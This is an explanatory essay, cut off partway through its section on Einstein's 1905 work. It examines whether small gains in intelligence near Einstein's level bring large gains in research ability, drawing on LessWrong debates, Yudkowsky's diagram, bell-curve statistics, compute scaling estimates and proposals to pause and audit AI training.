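# Do small gains in intelligence beyond Einstein's level bring large gains in research ability?

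## The claim and the argument for it

More intelligent people tend to discover more, but how much more is an open question, and a hard one near the top of the human range of ability. A mind slightly better than the best physicist alive might discover slightly more, or several times as much. The question is about returns to intelligence, meaning how much research output rises for a given rise in intelligence. Research output is whatever a person or system discovers, whether measured in papers, prizes, solved problems or time saved.

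Writers on AI risk care about this question because AI systems keep getting more capable. If small gains in intelligence around the level of the best scientists bring large gains in research ability, one seemingly ordinary upgrade could take a laboratory's AI from a good research assistant to a system far beyond any human scientist.

The fullest case for steep returns comes from a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk. Towards Keeperhood (2024), in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, argued that near Einstein's level "relatively small changes in intelligence can lead to large changes" in what a mind can accomplish. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

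1. Einstein was only a little better than the next best physicists at reasoning and at seeing deep connections.
2. He achieved far more than they did.
3. So research output rises steeply with intelligence near his level.
4. His brain was much like other physicists' brains and had no more training than theirs, so small differences between brains produced his advantage.
5. An AI near that level may therefore gain capability in a cascade, a run of gains in which one small improvement unlocks many others in quick succession.

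### How well the steps hold up

Step 2 needs little defense. Einstein wrote his 1905 papers while working full time in a patent office, and those papers alone would be enough for several distinguished careers.

For step 1, Towards Keeperhood gives no measurement of how far Einstein's intelligence exceeded that of his colleagues. A commenter under the post argued that if intelligence follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the cleverest person is probably only slightly cleverer than the next. Calculation supports this. The standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population, is 15 points on an IQ scale. If 1.5 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1900, were drawn from a bell curve, the expected gap between the first and the second would be about a sixth of an SD, or two to three IQ points.

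The bell curve is partly a convention, though. According to *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 LessWrong post, some IQ tests grade people on a curve, which makes the scores bell-shaped by definition, and there are no good data above about 145 to check the shape against. The commenter did not trust the curve that far out either, but still gave the conclusion a probability of at least 10%. Towards Keeperhood seems not to believe in the bell curve at all, and calls human intelligence "very heavy-tailed" in a footnote. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as wealth, a few cases are many times larger than the typical one. If intelligence were like that, Einstein could have been far more intelligent than his colleagues, and step 1 would be false. Perhaps the footnote is about achievement and step 1 is about something closer to the quality of a brain, but Towards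 Keeperhood never separates the two.

If step 1 is nonetheless right, one reason a small edge would matter so much is that the open problems in physics are the ones that defeated the physicists who tried them. Many of these problems are therefore only slightly too hard for the best people in the field, and someone a little better may be able to solve a large number of them. This would be a threshold effect, a large change in results when a smoothly growing quantity passes a certain value.

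Much then depends on how sharp the threshold is. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the chance of answering a typical IQ-test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If research problems behaved the same way, which is far from certain, and one physicist had a 5% chance of solving a given problem, a colleague with an IQ five points higher would have a chance of about 7.5%. That advantage is real but far less than tenfold. Five points would give a tenfold advantage only if the threshold were much sharper, or if the discovery took about six such successes in a row, since the advantage multiplies at every stage.

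Another commenter suspected that Einstein's record reflects his lead over other physicists. The leading researcher in a field makes the next discoveries and gets the credit for them, even if someone else would have made them soon afterwards. Such a lead is weak evidence about what intelligence can do in absolute terms. If every physicist in 1905 had been five IQ points cleverer, would physics as a whole have moved ten times as fast? Step 3 requires the answer to be something like yes, but Einstein's career alone can't show whether it is.

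Step 4 concerns brains rather than output. In machine learning, a hyperparameter is a setting that engineers fix before learning starts, such as a network's size or learning rate. Towards Keeperhood uses the word by analogy for inborn features of brains, and argues that since Einstein's brain did not need three times the training of an ordinary physics professor's, a modest change in these features must have made the difference. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, another LessWrong post, addresses the same puzzle. Human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, and doubling the size of an artificial network brings only a modest gain, yet people differ enormously in what they can do.

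Towards Keeperhood offers two explanations. The first is that something like "grokking" may set in around genius level. Grokking is when a network suddenly starts to generalise after a long period in which it seemed only to memorise. The second is that brains may gain more from small changes than transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

A third explanation is that the basic design of the human brain may already be as capable as Einstein's, and that evolution added restraints to most people because unusually reflective ancestors had fewer children. Einstein would then have had few of these restraints. Towards Keeperhood raises this possibility in a footnote, and a commenter offered a milder version, in which evolution had no reason to tune people for abstract physics and Einstein had the right tuning by chance. Either version is a problem for step 5, because AI developers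 deliberately tune their systems for mathematics and abstract reasoning, and so have probably already made many of the gains that evolution left available. Towards Keeperhood finds the explanation about restraints plausible but asks why Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann then stood so far above the runners-up, who presumably had few restraints too. The question is fair, but it infers a gap in ability from a gap in achievement, and that inference is what is in dispute.

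### Three claims in one word

The word "cascade" in step 5 covers three different claims. The first is that a slightly more intelligent mind discovers much more. The second is that, at that level, a small change in design, settings or computing power brings a large rise in intelligence. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next.

How much a gain in intelligence improves research ability need not depend on how hard the gain is to achieve. Suppose returns are steep, but each further IQ point requires twice the computing power of the last. Discoveries would multiply with every point, but the points would come slowly, and people could foresee how much computing power the next ones would need. If intelligence were instead easy to increase but returns were flat, a laboratory might raise its system well past Einstein's level in a month and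 find that further progress in physics still required a bigger telescope.

For recursive self-improvement to continue, a more intelligent system has to make more progress in AI research specifically, and that progress has to produce a further rise in intelligence at least as large as the one before. Otherwise the gains shrink with each round.

Towards Keeperhood rests its case mainly on steep returns to intelligence and on intelligence being cheap. The post's full title ends with the words "even without intelligence needing to improve intelligence". A footnote considers whether Einstein used a small initial edge to make himself repeatedly cleverer, and rejects this as the main reason for his success. Towards Keeperhood presents self-improvement as a further route to the same result. It says this route may even be the more important one, especially for AIs well beyond Einstein, and that AIs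 might speed up AI research before they match him in every respect.

A physicist's life is evidence about how much research ability extra intelligence brings, and perhaps about brains. It is not evidence about self-improvement, because Einstein could not redesign his own brain or build a better one. The commenter who brought in the bell curve pointed out that the level beyond which intelligence becomes easy to increase, if there is one, must have been above the AI systems of the time, because their training curves flattened out as usual, while a system that had reached that level would have kept improving.

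### The scale problem

If one physicist scores 150 on an intelligence test and another scores 155 and produces ten times as much physics, whether the returns to intelligence are steep depends on the measure used.

| Yardstick for ability | First physicist | Second physicist | How the returns look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 150 | 155 | Very steep: five more points, ten times the output |
| Rarity on a bell curve | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 8,100 | Fairly steep: 3.5 times as rare, ten times the output |
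| Output | 1 | 10 | Proportional: ten times the ability, ten times the output |

The facts are the same in every row, but the units of ability differ, and this changes the apparent shape of the returns. Whether a difference in intelligence is "small" or "large" depends on the units chosen, which is the scale problem. Saying that 155 is only 3% more than 150 does not solve it, because an IQ of zero does not mean no intelligence, so percentages of IQ are meaningless.

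This problem affects the argument about Einstein, because the claim that he was only a little cleverer than his colleagues assumes some scale. If that scale puts the top physicists close together, steep returns follow from the choice of scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made such a choice in a well-known diagram that places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. The scale problem may also explain how Towards Keeperhood could call human intelligence heavy-tailed and Einstein only slightly ahead, since both can be true on different scales.

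*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* accepts that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order is valid, but argues that some are more informative. It proposes the logarithm of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Taking the logarithm means counting tenfold increases. On this scale, the success rates of AI systems on test after test follow symmetrical S-shaped curves of roughly similar width, much as human success rates do on the IQ scale. A commenter objected that people who write AI tests choose the difficulty so that systems neither fail completely nor finish too soon, and that the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. Even if the objection fails, a scale for ability does not show how much research output each step along it brings.

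The claim about Einstein's level is meaningful only as a relation between two separately measured quantities. For example, one can ask how much more time an AI saves its users when its developer uses ten times as much compute to train it. The answer doesn't depend on how intelligence is scaled, because intelligence is not part of the question.

Towards Keeperhood comes close to such a comparison. It says that doubling the training compute is intuitively a much bigger change than drawing a brain 6.4 SDs above the average instead of one 5.4 SDs above it. Intuition is a poor guide here, because on a bell curve a brain at 5.4 SDs is one in 30 million and a brain at 6.4 SDs is one in 13 billion.

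Two sources give rough estimates of how many SDs of intelligence extra compute adds. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, give or take a factor of two. At that rate a doubling adds 15 points, or one SD, so the two changes that Towards Keeperhood compares are the same size. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a lower rate of a little over one SD for each tenfold increase, with "huge error bars". This estimate is based partly on comparing the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human percentiles. At this rate a doubling adds only about a third of an SD, and a full SD takes roughly seven times the compute. Because the two rates differ by a factor of nearly three, anyone who calls a step in ability small should say how much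 compute it would take.

Redwood Research thinks that returns among AI researchers are heavy-tailed, and that the best researcher at a company gets much more out of the same computing power than the median one. Part of this skill is called research taste, the ability to choose which problems and experiments to pursue. The argument about Einstein rests on extrapolating beyond the human range, and Redwood acknowledges that returns might fall off sharply just past that range, with no sign of this within it.

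A measure can also mislead by leaving something out. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), is a good example. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together by this measure, although nearly three years of progress separate them. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

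The models' huge gain in ability came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward that comes after they learn to predict text. It teaches them to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not reflect this training, so anyone who took perplexity for intelligence would wrongly conclude that a negligible gain in intelligence had brought the huge gain in ability. Similarly, if Einstein was only a little ahead in whatever people mean by intelligence, the rest of his lead may have come from other qualities. One commenter under Towards Keeperhood's post credited him with creativity more than raw brainpower.

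The same questions apply to every case offered as evidence, whether it is Einstein, a child prodigy, a chess program or an AI laboratory. What was measured? How large was the increase in ability, measured separately from output, and how large was the gain in output? Could anything else have caused that gain?

### How much warning people would have

Towards Keeperhood thinks AI developers should stop advancing capabilities altogether, since nobody knows how to align AIs far smarter than people with human interests. The post's advice to developers who carry on anyway is to watch how quickly a system improves in training, and to stop and audit it when it improves unusually fast. If warning signs show up, they should keep training halted and work with governments and other laboratories to gain time. If the audit finds nothing, they should scale up slowly and keep auditing. They should be especially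 careful with new architectures and training methods, because one of them might gain far more from each unit of compute than transformers do. Towards Keeperhood also distrusts forecasts that extrapolate from compute alone, because they ignore how much Einstein and the average person differ in ability despite having similar brains.

A signal of the kind described in *Towards Keeperhood* appeared in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied Pachocki's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

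Pachocki published the numbers together with a proposal that resembles "stop and audit", with the stopping points fixed in advance. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes him asking developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until people have become better, by some concrete standard, at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for safeguards before each step up in capability. The scale problem also affects shared limits. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their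 perplexity per piece, so the same limit would apply to the two companies at different levels of ability.

Watching the training curve is a better way to detect a jump in ability than a jump in research output caused by a small gain in ability. If a small change of settings raises ability sharply, the rise will appear in the curve. If ability climbs smoothly and only output rises sharply, the curve will look ordinary even when the system starts making discoveries that no human could. The warning would then have to come from measurements of output or research skill, which are getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this difficulty for the abilities that matter in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

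As a rough illustration, suppose that AI systems gain 50 IQ points a year, which is the guess in *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* for recent progress. If output rises tenfold with every five points, as it did for the two physicists, a system goes from matching a very good physicist to producing ten times as much in about five weeks. If output only doubles with every 15 points, the same gain takes a year. Self-improvement would shorten both times. A main concern in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is that such a rapid advance could outpace society's capacity to prepare. If returns are as steep as in the first case, people would have only about five weeks to prepare even without self-improvement.

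## How far apart the least and most intelligent humans are

How quickly an AI could go from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's depends on how far apart the two are. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known claim that they are close with a diagram, which he used in his lectures and published in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. The diagram is a horizontal line without units. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, the last two almost side by side, and the line continues far to the right of them.

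Yudkowsky's reason is that the idiot's brain and Einstein's have nearly the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls whatever set Einstein apart "engine tweaks". He thinks the gap in intelligence between the idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger, and that a chimpanzee could not tell the idiot from Einstein.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky reserved that end for minds such as a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, though he admits that fictional minds prove nothing. The two may have had different quantities in mind. Hofstadter is right if the line measures contributions to physics, since almost everyone else is at zero. For differences in brain design, Yudkowsky has a case, but the anatomy he lists doesn't support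 it, because chimpanzees also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

Many readers also took the diagram as a forecast that AI would get from the idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly. Yudkowsky does not say this in the essay, but it is the reading that later events could test.

### The gap between first and second

Einstein's rivals were other leading physicists, so the argument for steep returns requires a finer comparison than the diagram's, between the most intelligent person and the second most intelligent. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the gap between them can be calculated. *Does exceptionalism persist as sample size gets large* (2011), a thread on a mathematics forum, gives the rule that among n people the first leads the second by about 1/√(2 ln n) SDs on average, which is 0.155 SD for a billion people.

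*Maximal spacing around order statistics* gives a sharper formula, in which the top person's expected lead over the next is roughly one divided by the number of people per SD at the score that only one person in n exceeds. For a billion people, that score is 6 SDs above the mean, and there are about six people per SD there, so the expected lead is 0.16 SD, or 2.4 IQ points.

| Population | Expected lead of first over second | In IQ points |
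|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 SD | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 SD | 4.4 |
| 1 million | 0.20 SD | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.16 SD | 2.4 |

The size of the population makes little difference. Most people in 1900 never had a chance to study physics, so Einstein competed with a smaller pool of people, but cutting the pool from a billion to a million adds less than one point to the expected lead.

Einstein could still, by chance, have been further ahead than the most intelligent person in a population is on average. Among a billion people, the chance that the first leads the second by at least five IQ points is about 1 in 8. The chance of a lead of at least 15 points, or one standard deviation, is about 1 in 700.

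The statistician Karl Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same curve. Galton, a Victorian pioneer of statistics, had asked how a competition should divide its prize money between the winner and the runner-up. By Pearson's figures, the first of 100 competitors leads the second by 0.36 SD, and the second leads the third by 0.20 SD, while neighbours in the middle of the list are only about 0.025 SD apart. Pearson concluded that people like Newton and Shakespeare "have no close compeers", and that ordinary chance is enough to explain their isolation. The gap at the top is much larger than the gaps in the middle, but still small compared with the whole spread, which for 100 people is about 5 SDs.

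In Galton's prize problem, a small lead can also earn a large reward. If the organisers pay the winner and the runner-up according to how far each beats the third competitor, the winner receives nearly three times as much as the runner-up, for a lead equivalent to about five IQ points. Physicists may receive credit in a similar way, if nobody becomes famous for work that several others could have done.

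All of these figures assume a bell curve. The forum thread cites a proof by Mudholkar, Chaubey and Tian that the lead shrinks towards zero as a normally distributed population grows. With an exponential distribution, whose upper tail thins out more slowly, the expected lead is the same among a hundred people as among a billion. With a Pareto distribution, a common model for large fortunes, the lead grows with the population.

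IQ scores cannot show which of these curves intelligence follows, because test designers rank people and fit the scores to a bell curve. If they did the same with wealth, the richest person in a billion would score about two points more than the second richest, whether the difference between them was a thousand dollars or a hundred billion. Likewise, a two-point lead in IQ shows who ranks higher and how rare such a person is, but not how much better that person thinks.

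Some abilities can be measured in natural units. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, compared the best and worst out of a thousand people on such abilities, including physical ones. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst.

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects evidence for a much wider spread. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large relative to the range of intelligence below it, but is unsure how much of these differences comes from general ability and how much from learning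 or from qualities that have little to do with thinking.

Wechsler's and Shockley's figures can be reconciled because producing a research paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, having an idea and persisting until the work is finished. If one researcher is twice as good as another at each of four such tasks, and the advantages multiply, the first produces sixteen times as much. Modest differences in basic abilities may therefore lead to enormous differences in output, as the argument about Einstein requires. But the multiplication works the same way at every level of ability, so it gives no reason to expect anything special near Einstein's.

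### Slow cars and broken cars

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued that even if Yudkowsky is right that all human brains have nearly the same design, it does not follow that an AI developer whose system has reached the idiot's level can get to Einstein's with a few tweaks. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look much the same, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A motor enthusiast is building his own car, which is still slower than any in the yard. Because the cars are so similar, he expects that once his car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

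The enthusiast is wrong because the slow cars are fast cars with something broken. A mechanic can mend a fuel tank in an afternoon because the rest of a fast car is already there. The enthusiast has no design for a fast car, and Grace estimates that he has about two centuries of work ahead. Less intelligent people may likewise have imperfect copies of a design that worked well in Einstein, but an AI that performs as badly as they do need not have that design at all.

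Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, and that AI passed the level of a dead human years ago without quickly reaching the level of a live one. A commenter objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and replied that her point was that brains can differ in important ways that their structure does not reveal.

Harmful mutations could be the broken parts. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually because the people who carry them have only slightly fewer children. The number of harmful mutations in the population settles at the level where they are removed as fast as they arise. As AI Impacts explains, that level depends on the mutation rate, how strongly selection favours intelligence and how much damage the average mutation does. It doesn't depend on how hard it would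 be to design a better brain. People would vary in intelligence whether improving the design was easy or nearly impossible, so the variation is weak evidence of how hard it is.

Scott Alexander found this explanation incomplete in a 2017 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Mutations may explain why people vary, but the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. A steadily improving AI should therefore go from average human ability to Einstein's level very quickly, yet chess programs took decades to go from the level of average players to that of the best.

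Alexander suggests that brains may be built for other things. The brain performs very complicated calculations to catch a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a girl whose parents have blocked everything except Minecraft on her expensive gaming computer, so she has to build a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A poor chess player may likewise use only a tiny share of the brain's power, while a master has found a way to use much more. The worst human players would then be close to the worst chess possible, and a program would have to improve across nearly the whole scale. Alexander offers driving as a counterexample, because it relies on abilities that evolution did build into the brain, yet self-driving cars at the time were stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

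Alexander also considers that the human range may be immense. On a "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of an AI's climb would then lie inside the human range. As a rough check, he compares brain volumes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and range from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The gap between the smallest man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's is therefore 550 cubic centimetres, not much more than the spread of 450 among the men. Brain volume is a very weak proxy for intelligence, as Alexander says, and he invented the animal scores to illustrate the idea, so they show little more than that a wide human range is possible.

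Genetics suggests that a human brain could be far more intelligent than Einstein's. Much of the variation in IQ seems to come, as with height, from many common gene variants that each have a tiny effect, and nobody has ever come close to having the best combination. Suppose that 10,000 variants each push intelligence up or down by one unit, like coin tosses. The SD is then 100 units, and a person with every favourable variant would be 10,000 units, or 100 SDs, above the average. Rare harmful mutations probably explain only part of the variation. If they explained all of it, the best possible human brain would be one without such mutations, and Einstein's may have been close to that.

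The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people about 100 SDs above average. The effects would surely stop adding up long before then, but even a small fraction of that gain would put someone far above Einstein. This supports the idea that small adjustments to a brain can achieve a great deal, but only for someone who already has a human brain to adjust, and AI developers have to build their systems from scratch.

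### One more standard deviation or twice the compute

In *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, Towards Keeperhood treats Einstein's brain as the result of a lucky draw of hyperparameters, and considers a draw at 6.4 standard deviations instead of 5.4 a smaller change than doubling an AI's training compute.

The comparison fits badly with the claim that Einstein was only slightly ahead. On a bell curve, someone at 5.4 SDs would rank about thirty-third among a billion people, and the second-best person would be at about 5.9 SDs. A gap of a full SD is six times the expected lead of the best person over the second-best.

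A laboratory that picked its settings at random, as happens in nature, would also need about 430 times as many draws to gain the extra standard deviation (SD), while doubling the compute only doubles the cost. The extra SD is a smaller change than doubling the compute only in the sense that two brains one SD apart are physically very similar.

That physical similarity is the stronger part of the argument. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* argues that differences in brain size are too small to explain how much people differ in intelligence. If that is right, and the same is true of neuron count and the amount of experience people learn from, some other features of brains must matter a great deal. One candidate is the speed at which connections between neurons change, which would roughly correspond to the learning rate of an artificial network.

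It is unclear whether AI systems have similar settings that nobody has yet got right. The commenter who suggested that evolution never tuned people for abstract physics thought this unlikely, since AI developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning. In the commenter's analogy, most humans are like a powerful language model whose final training covered only tasks such as finding food and surviving. The model has a lot of raw ability but does badly on mathematics because nobody trained it to apply that ability there. Savant syndrome, in which people have one extraordinary skill, suggests that small differences between brains can unlock such abilities.

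Yudkowsky fears a sudden leap in AI, but his essay supports this reply. He writes that humans are adapted to chase deer and argue over shares of the meat, and that Einstein doing physics with such a brain was like building "the fastest car ever to be made entirely out of Jello". If he is right, Einstein's lead over other people is better evidence of how poorly human brains suit physics than of what happens when a mind built for physics improves a little.

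Another commenter replied that somebody could still surprise the world by inventing a better method of tuning. Later events supported this. The post and its comments date from May 2024, and later that year OpenAI released its first reasoning models, whose much greater ability came from reinforcement learning.

This also weakens a reply Grace gave in 2015. A commenter had suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of a design they already had, and she answered that it would be strange for AI developers to have a good design but only broken, easily repaired versions of it. Developers seem to have been in roughly that position in 2024. But the repair was a training method they had to invent, and it worked on models well below Einstein's level, so it is not evidence that small changes have larger effects near that level.

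### Chimpanzees and culture

Human evolution is a striking case of a modest change in brains with enormous results. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the argument. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but otherwise very similar in its gross anatomy, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved a little at a time, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that there was at least one threshold along the way, as there is in a nuclear chain reaction, and that AI may have thresholds too.

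Yudkowsky's 2008 diagram places the chimpanzee far from the village idiot because their brains differ in design. In 2025 he and Soares described the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". These claims can both be true if the village idiot's brain and Einstein's are even more alike in design. But if a slight upgrade can account for the difference between chimpanzees and astronauts, similar brains can produce very different results, and the diagram gives little reason to think that the village idiot and Einstein are close in ability.

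On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares also note how quickly AI models grow. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is more than six triplings, each nearly as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved enormously, but no single tripling produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows what carried humans over the threshold, and they do not claim it was size alone. They suggest communication, abstract concepts or a mixture of many factors that all had to be good enough. They also accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which has had some knowledge of both from the start.

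Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in a long written conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021. He had once found the chimpanzee argument fairly compelling, but came to think that a sharp shift in culture caused part of the human leap, and that nothing like it would happen in AI training. The timing supports him. Humans with brains much like ours have existed for around a hundred thousand years, and for nearly all of that time they had no writing, let alone science. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) similarly ties human achievement to large communities of knowledge, which language, and especially writing, made possible.

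Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains why the shift was so abrupt. Animals in each generation perform many billions of steps of learning during their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, and only slight changes in their genes carry over. Once a species can pass on what it learns, it starts to keep knowledge that every earlier generation lost. AI developers have never had to discard what their systems learn in training, so they have no comparable gain to make.

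Culture can't fully explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees raised in human families never learned to hold a conversation. An experiment from the 1960s gives a rough idea of the difference in learning itself. Monkeys needed about 1,470 attempts to learn to pick the odd one out from a set of objects, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. Chimpanzees were closer to the children than the children were to the best human group, although age and schooling account for much of that second gap. One simple puzzle can't settle how humans and chimpanzees are spaced on a scale of intelligence, but these results look nothing like a scale on which all humans are close together and chimpanzees are far away.

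Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that AI would have advantages that human brains lack. People cannot enlarge their brains or join them together, but a developer may be able to run more and more of an AI. He also thought it was a mistake to treat culture as a peculiarity of human history that would never recur. Human history looks complicated because people know its details, he argued, and the history of AI will probably have strange thresholds of its own.

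Ngo replied that humans would smooth these out, because at any point people can do whatever the AI can't. Early humans had no such help, and he argued that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had taught them its culture. Yudkowsky accepted part of this and expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass human industry altogether.

The chimpanzee comparison is of limited use for the question about Einstein because he and the village idiot are on the same side of the threshold. Both have whatever lets humans share a language and a culture. Yudkowsky did suggest a threshold nearer the top. He told Ngo that humanity began doing science only recently, and probably at the point where its cleverest members were just able to start. If so, the best scientists are only just good enough for the work, and a somewhat better mind might find it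 much easier. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a lot of room above Einstein, but it doesn't show whether output would rise steeply or steadily above his level. Yudkowsky himself was unsure whether less gifted people could have started science by taking longer.

### How long AI took to cross the range

By then Yudkowsky had begun to revise the diagram. He told Ngo that he now saw the interval from the village idiot to Einstein as "a little broader", because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional to world-beating play. He still expected it would be "quite weird" to live for a long time with AIs that could converse like humans and were ambitious enough to run their own companies, but weren't much good at science.

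In 2025 someone wrote on X that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and attributed the error partly to youthful idealism. He added that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the matter. He also said that the period in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history (about five years), and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

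Readers then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Several had always taken the diagram to be about the vast range of possible intelligence above Einstein, which no chatbot could have disproved. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but he did not retract anything about the range above Einstein.

The concession matters because people had used the diagram to forecast very fast progress. Alexander gave the example of an AI that reaches an average person's level on January 1st and Einstein's on January 2nd. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky defined a fast takeoff as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Even counting from 2024, AI systems spent well over a year in the range.

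Some of his defenders argue that the overall performance of current systems may climb slowly through the human range because their abilities are uneven, even if the distance from an idiot's reasoning to Einstein's is short. A language model knows far more than any person, and this can make up for weaker reasoning. Their evidence is that people still learn much more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. A critic answered that developers have hardly tried to make game programs learn from few games, since a program can easily play more games against itself.

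Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject the idea that intelligence can be placed on a single line. In their account, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and any method of combining these into one number is arbitrary. An AI can be superhuman at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. There is then no single date when it reaches the idiot's level or Einstein's, and the time between the two depends on which tasks one counts.

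Alexander considered uneven abilities in 2017 and found it odd that a computer's superhuman strengths and subhuman weaknesses should so often average out within the human range. A reader of his post offered the good explanation that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets. If so, the well-known cases of slow progress through the human range partly reflect which contests people choose to hold, and AI may have crossed that range very fast in areas where nobody was comparing it with humans.

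Another defence is that language models learn by imitating human text, and the internet has plenty of ordinary writing but very little by people like Einstein. On this account, the models quickly reached the level of their data and then slowed down because each further step required new research. A sceptic objected that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete kept growing, if anything slightly faster, after developers shifted away from training ever larger models on text.

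The two sides were partly measuring different things. The sceptic was comparing successive models over several years, while the defender meant a single training run, in which a network goes from random noise to something like human ability within months, with no new ideas from anyone. Researchers then need many small improvements to make the next model, even though the finished models are as alike in design as Yudkowsky said human brains are. A training method that took a model past the level of its human data in one run could still cross the human range as quickly as the diagram led people to expect.

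## Einstein's work from 1905 to 1915

Einstein is the main example of a small lead in intelligence bringing a large lead in discoveries. His lead in discoveries is enormous if measured by fame, but it can also be measured by how long physicists would have waited for each of his results if he had never worked on it. Historians know enough about his four great achievements of this decade to allow rough estimates of that wait, which run from about a year to several decades.

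### Light quanta

In 1900 the physicist Max Planck found a formula for how much light of each frequency a hot object gives off. To derive it, he assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets, or quanta, whose size is proportional to the light's frequency. He did not conclude that light itself consists of packets.

As Giulini and Straumann (2006) explain in *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*, Einstein showed in March 1905 that classical physics implies an infinite amount of energy in the light inside a hot cavity. He then compared high-frequency light with a gas. If n molecules move freely in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half at once is (1/2)ⁿ. Einstein found that light of high frequency ν and total energy E follows the same rule, with n equal to E/hν, where h is Planck's constant. The light therefore behaves like E/hν separate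 particles, each with energy hν.

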